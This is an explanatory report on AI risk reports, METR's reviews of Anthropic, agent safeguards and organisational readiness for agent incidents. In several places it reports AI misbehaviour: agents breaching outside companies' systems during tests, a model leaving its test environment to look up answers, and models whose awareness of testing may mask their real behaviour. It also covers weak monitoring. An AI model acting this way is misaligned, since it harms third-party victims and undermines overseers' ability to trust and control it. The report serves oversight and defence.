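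The reviewers agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, since a company needs a risk report most when the risk is high.

Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the public version, Anthropic did acknowledge that monitoring missed some of the work done by agents inside the company. It withheld the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a sensible precaution, because a future model could learn from them, but it left the public with too favourable a picture.

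The public version was also more reassuring about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a doubling of the pace of progress is one of the company's thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The private version considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

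METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mostly clear but the argument weak in places, and warned that the model's awareness of tests could make its good behaviour less meaningful. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. Anthropic revised its documents in response to both reviews, and METR then reviewed the revisions. Anthropic's comments on the October review led METR to make minor changes that did not affect its conclusions.

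### When limited capability stops being enough

A developer may argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. This argument is not evidence that the model is aligned or that monitoring works, and it no longer holds once models become capable enough.

How long the argument lasts depends on how far a model is from being dangerous and how quickly it improves. If a model would need *m* times its present ability to cause a catastrophe, and ability grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time left in years is

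*t* = ln *m* / ln *g*

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, at least a threefold increase from under ten minutes a year earlier. With a tenfold margin, the argument would hold for about 2.1 years if growth were threefold a year, and for less than 1.3 years if it were sixfold.

These figures only illustrate the relationship, because nobody knows the margin and the length of a programming task is a poor measure of the ability to sabotage a company. Abilities may also change suddenly, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models already have covert abilities it has missed. The argument could therefore stop holding before anyone notices.

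In its first risk report, Anthropic claimed that its conclusion would also hold for future models within a defined scope, as METR (2025) noted. Extending a conclusion like this looks harder to justify after the October review. METR's judgement applies to models that existed in July, and Anthropic has since released others, including Claude Fable 5.2.

Once developers can no longer argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, they have to rely on safeguards and evidence of the models' good tendencies, as Anthropic's policy recognises. But METR found these the least persuasive parts of Anthropic's case, and the frameworks' median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Developers need to strengthen these safeguards and this evidence while they can still make the capability argument, because they may have little time to build and test better monitoring after finding that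 a new model is dangerous.

### What reviewers may see and publish

Reviewers can judge only what a company shows them. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but did neither. In the 2025 grading, all 12 companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

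Anthropic has since offered better terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from 15 October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information.

That right mattered a great deal in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive non-public data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate reason, particularly for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions mean readers have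 to take METR's word for much of the assessment. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

Redaction was less of a problem in a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it identifies.

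Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

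METR's ties did not stop it from publishing harsh criticism in October, so the charge that it can't be independent seems too strong. The point about power is harder to answer, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't dismiss them. The auditors whom six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord may face the same problem.

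Even a reviewer with little power can lead a company to examine itself more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the records of the January incident, which their first search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR.

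## Readiness of organisations that deploy agents or may be harmed by them

Outside reviewers such as METR examine the companies that build the most capable models, but a company that rents an agent usually has to judge its own readiness. A company that uses no agents may not realise it has anything to prepare for, although someone else's agent could break into its systems.

### What companies report about themselves

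In June and July 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*). "At least experimenting" covers everything from one employee trying an agent for a week to agents handling every invoice. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI.

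The figure measures adoption, so it doesn't show how many of these companies are prepared for an agent that oversteps its limits. To measure that, a survey would have to cover whether companies keep a list of their agents, limit the agents' access, log their actions and can stop them. Even honest answers would probably overstate how prepared the companies are.

| Question | How an honest "yes" could be wrong |
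|---|---|
| Do you keep a list of your agents? | It omits agents that employees set up themselves or that came with an update to other software |
| Do you limit their access? | Someone chose the permissions for a trial, and nobody has reviewed them since |
| Do you log their actions? | The logs contain the agent's answers but not the files it opened |
| Can you stop them? | Nobody has ever tried, or the only person who knows how is on holiday |

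Self-reported incident counts are even less reliable, because a company that keeps no logs will notice few incidents and may report the fewest. A drill gives better evidence, because a manager who picks an agent at random and asks staff to stop it will learn in ten minutes whether they can.

Few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, according to In-Q-Tel's slides on its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, runs exercises in which organisations rehearse such failures. Its claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is promoting its own guidebook. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) similarly describes security chiefs who are struggling to keep agents with too many permissions from causing unintended harm.

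### What the makers of agents disclose

A customer's readiness also depends on the product. If an agent has no stop button, the customer must improvise, for instance by suspending the agent's account or disconnecting a server. The AI Agent Index, compiled by Staufer and colleagues at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, is the most detailed inventory of what makers disclose about such features. It covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents, with 45 pieces of information on each, as of 31 December 2025.

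Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and testing, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The share was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66%, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44%. Buyers can therefore learn the least from public sources about the safety and testing of the agents most likely to be connected to a company's records.

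| Safeguard | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and on what tools can do | 8, mainly consumer products |
| Isolation from other systems | 9 document it |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 provide it |
| Monitoring of use | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the customer reaches a usage limit |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 document one; 4 that act autonomously do not |
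| Testing by outsiders | 3 document it; for 23 there is no information |

For loss of control, the most worrying products are the four that act autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms that do have a control, administrators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An administrator who suspects that the invoice agent is misbehaving may hesitate to stop it if that also shuts down customer service.

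The makers of business platforms often leave safeguards to their customers. The makers of seven of the 13 business products let customers set up guardrails but document no isolation. With HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, the customer decides which actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically, such as when a database record changes, can work in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the maker nor the customer sees the whole system. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model.

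These figures are based on public documents and some demonstrations, not tests of how the agents behaved, so they may leave out undocumented safeguards and include documented ones that don't work. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some products have probably improved since the end of 2025. But a safeguard that customers can't find out about is of little use to them in an emergency, and they can't compare products on it before they buy.

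Official certificates give buyers little information about the safety of a particular agent. Most of the makers cite general security or management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, but only four agents had safety documentation about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A buyer could ask the maker how to stop a single agent, what its logs record, and who has tested it with its tools connected, since a certificate doesn't cover these points.

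### Why human approval wears out

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's risky actions, but the products in the Index vary widely in when they require approval. Three coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while four browser agents ask only before steps such as payments. Six business platforms can run agents that react to an event, such as a new email, without human involvement during the task.

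Asking users to approve an agent's actions more often doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) describes a user who considers a request carefully on Monday but approves it by reflex on Wednesday, after making the same decision fifty times a day. The user has almost no sign of which request is dangerous. Security teams have the same problem with alarms that are nearly always false. Darinor is a small firm that sells security assessments, and its account is an observation, not a measurement.

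Suppose a company's agent for processing invoices takes 300 steps an hour for eight hours and needs a person to approve each one. Reviewing those 2,400 requests at 15 seconds each would take one person ten hours, and 15 seconds is too short to compare an invoice with an order. If one request in 500 is wrong, the reviewer would have to find about five bad requests a day. The company would have to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down, or accept that nobody really reads the requests, which costs nothing until something goes wrong.

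The company could instead require approval only before the agent pays more than $5,000 or changes a supplier's bank details. If the agent makes 12 such requests a day, a reviewer can spend three minutes on each and finish in 36 minutes.

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from the Black Hat security conference in August, reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that experts don't always recommend human approval as the safeguard. By contrast, Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that agents need verifiable human authorisation. An approval is verifiable if the company can prove that a particular person gave it, for example with a physical security key. This prevents an agent or an intruder from faking consent, which an ordinary "Allow" button may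 not do. However, a tired reviewer can still tap a security key without considering the request.

The two views are compatible if companies require approval only for a few important actions. Sarginson's proposal makes those approvals trustworthy, and the critics' proposals deal with the thousands of other steps that nobody has time to review.

### Limits that software enforces

Darinor proposes treating human review as scarce, reserving it for decisions where a mistake would do the most damage, and enforcing rules in software everywhere else. Markus Nispel's TechRadar opinion article, *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, begins with an agent that finds a network fault at two in the morning. Before repairing the fault, the agent has the surrounding software check that the change is within company policy. Waiting for a sleepy engineer to approve the repair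 would have prolonged the fault and might not have made the repair safer.

A series of actions can cause harm even if each one is permitted. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it. Her example is an agent that restarts a failing service to restore it. One restart is harmless and within policy, but repeated restarts may worsen the failure if restarting is the wrong remedy. A rule that checks each action separately would allow every restart, so the company also has to limit how often the agent may repeat an action.

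At the invoice company, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Allowed, and logged |
| Pay a known supplier up to $5,000 | Allowed, but software stops all such payments once they reach $20,000 in a day |
| Pay a larger sum or change bank details | A named person approves it with a security key |
| Change anything in a supplier's system | Blocked |
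| Try the same failed step a fourth time | Software pauses the agent and alerts the administrator |

The daily cap is especially useful to a small firm because it works when nobody is monitoring the agent. If the agent starts making wrong payments on Friday evening and the administrator reads the alert on Monday morning, the $20,000 cap applies on each of four calendar days, so the agent can pay out at most $80,000 without approval. The owner can decide in advance whether the firm could survive losing that much, and lower the cap if not.

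Software limits depend on someone anticipating the problem. Someone also has to keep the limits up to date, and a company will soon raise a cap that blocks urgent payments every month. Townsend's title suggests that security chiefs are trying to restrain agents without making them useless. The practical approach for a small company is to start with tasks where it could tolerate the worst outcome, as the six cyber agencies advised in May.

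### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

A company that uses no agents avoids all these problems, but attackers may still use an agent against it. This danger became more pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

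This is an efficient way to share a dangerous model with defenders. If the maker of widely used software fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the fix, including those too small to be invited. The programme helps less with weaknesses that customers create themselves, such as an old server someone forgot to disconnect or a password shared across an office.

How much difference the model made was disputed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. In April, this ability was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

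A software maker mainly needs help finding flaws, because it can often fix one without building a full attack, although a working attack shows which flaws are urgent. An attacker who targets companies that are slow to update doesn't need to find new flaws, since public lists describe thousands of known ones. This attacker mostly needs skill at building attacks, and AI's improvement at that is better established than its improvement at finding flaws. This is a reason not to assume that early access through Project Glasswing put defenders ahead, though it doesn't make the project a mistake.

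The head start from the restricted release also lasted only about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Software makers may have fixed many flaws in that time, but each fix protects only the customers who have installed it.

### Whether smaller organisations can update in time

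When a software maker publishes a fix, it also tells attackers that there was a flaw. Customers are then in a race to install the fix before someone builds an attack. Suppose a company installs fixes every *T* days, attackers need *e* days to build a working attack, and fixes come out at random times between the company's updates. If *e* is less than *T*, the average time for which each flaw leaves the company exposed is

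(*T* − *e*)² / 2*T*

If *e* is longer than *T*, the company always installs the fix in time.

| How often the company updates | Attack takes 10 days to build | Attack takes 1 day to build |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 6.7 days exposed | 14.0 days exposed |
| Every 7 days | None | 2.6 days exposed |
| Every day | None | None |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the effect of faster exploitation. The company that updates weekly used to be safe from attacks on published flaws and no longer is, although its practice hasn't changed. The company that updates monthly is exposed for about twice as long as before.

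Small organisations can install security fixes faster than large ones. A ten-person firm whose laptops and online services update themselves may install a fix within a day, while a bank may test it for weeks to make sure nothing breaks. The hardest cases are organisations with old or specialised equipment and few technical staff, such as a clinic with a scanner that runs only on outdated software. The best protection for equipment that nobody can update quickly is to keep it off the internet and separate from other systems.

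Fast updates also don't protect against unpublished flaws, some of which OpenAI's agents used in July. Companies therefore need to be able to detect intruders and restore their data. Many small firms would have to hire help for this, and it may be scarce when they need it. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that Palo Alto Networks researchers warn that security teams will have to make structural changes to handle their workload. The company sells security products and incident response, so it benefits from this warning. If the warning is right, a firm that first looks for help on the day of a break-in may have to wait behind customers who already have a contract.

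### When the intruder is somebody else's agent

An AI agent can harm a company even if nobody intended an attack. The summer's best-known cases involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but there were others. TechTarget's article on rogue agents reports that Meta said on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside company's systems during a security test. Days later, researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers. A company can't protect itself by choosing its own AI supplier carefully, because several developers run such tests and the agent that breaks in may come from one it has no relationship with.

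The victim may not be able to tell that the intruder is an agent. Only seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index publish stable identifiers that let a website recognise them, and six identify themselves much as an ordinary person's browser would. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check where they came from. If all agents did this, a website's owner could complain to the right company within minutes. Signing would help less with an agent that has left its test environment, because such an agent might not sign its requests.

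The security training organisation SANS has published a nine-question self-check based on the failures in one incident. One question is whether a company's response plan covers a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. Another is whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only say it had found no evidence of tampering. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could report only that it saw no sign of changes to its public models and datasets. To prove that its files are unchanged, a company needs trustworthy copies or digital fingerprints of them from before the break-in.

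SANS also asks what a company would do if its AI supplier refused to analyse material from the attack. Filters that stop criminals from getting help with hacking can also block a victim who submits malicious software for analysis. A company that depends on AI to investigate intrusions should find out beforehand whether its supplier makes exceptions for defenders, or have another model ready that it can run itself.

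Victims have legal duties as well. Chatzitheodorou explains in *Four clocks, one incident* that since 11 September 2026 a single incident in the EU can start four separate notification deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, added a fourth deadline to the three set by rules on network security, data protection and medical devices. All four apply only to some companies, such as certain makers of software used with medical devices. She considers the first report the greatest risk, because regulators and customers may judge every later account against it.

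The victim of an agent may have to describe the incident before anyone knows what caused it. EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a breach to notify the regulator. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July. A European company that had discovered a similar break-in on the 16th would have had to report it by the 19th, and would probably have described an unknown human attacker. A company in that position should report only what it has established and say that the intruder's identity is unknown.

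### Whether the October practices neglect victims

Parnes argued on 3 December that the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA leave victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response and would gain customers if more organisations prepared in case they became victims. His complaint still deserves an answer because it can be checked against the practices.

NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to coordinate with affected parties and let outsiders report incidents to them. These measures could have shortened the confusion in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face spent days investigating the same events separately.

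But the practices are voluntary, and they help a victim only if the developer follows them and knows that there is a victim. Anthropic discovered its oldest case after about seven months, and until then a promise to coordinate could not help the victim.

The NSA calls the practices particularly important for people who defend networks, including military contractors' networks. The harms it lists include stolen data and compromised systems, which affect victims as much as developers. Network defenders can learn from the guidance what an agent might do. Ordinary incident-response guidance is more useful after a break-in, because shutting out an intruder and restoring data are much the same whether the intruder is a person or an agent.

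Parnes's complaint is strongest where ordinary guidance doesn't cover the victim's situation. The victim needs information that only the developer has: what the agent copied, which passwords it took, where the data went and whether any copies remain. Victims never expect to get this from a criminal, but a developer could provide it. A victim who has no contract with the developer, though, may have no quick way to insist on it. NIST's plans don't obviously fill this gap. The work it announced in November includes new resources for model developers and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, but someone whose server an agent has broken into may be none of the three.

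The incident-reporting rules in California, New York and the EU's AI Act require developers to report to governments. Lawmakers could also require a developer to tell every victim it can identify, within a fixed number of days, what its agent did and took. The developer would already have most of this information from its own investigation, so the extra cost would be small, and victims could change any stolen passwords before someone else used them.
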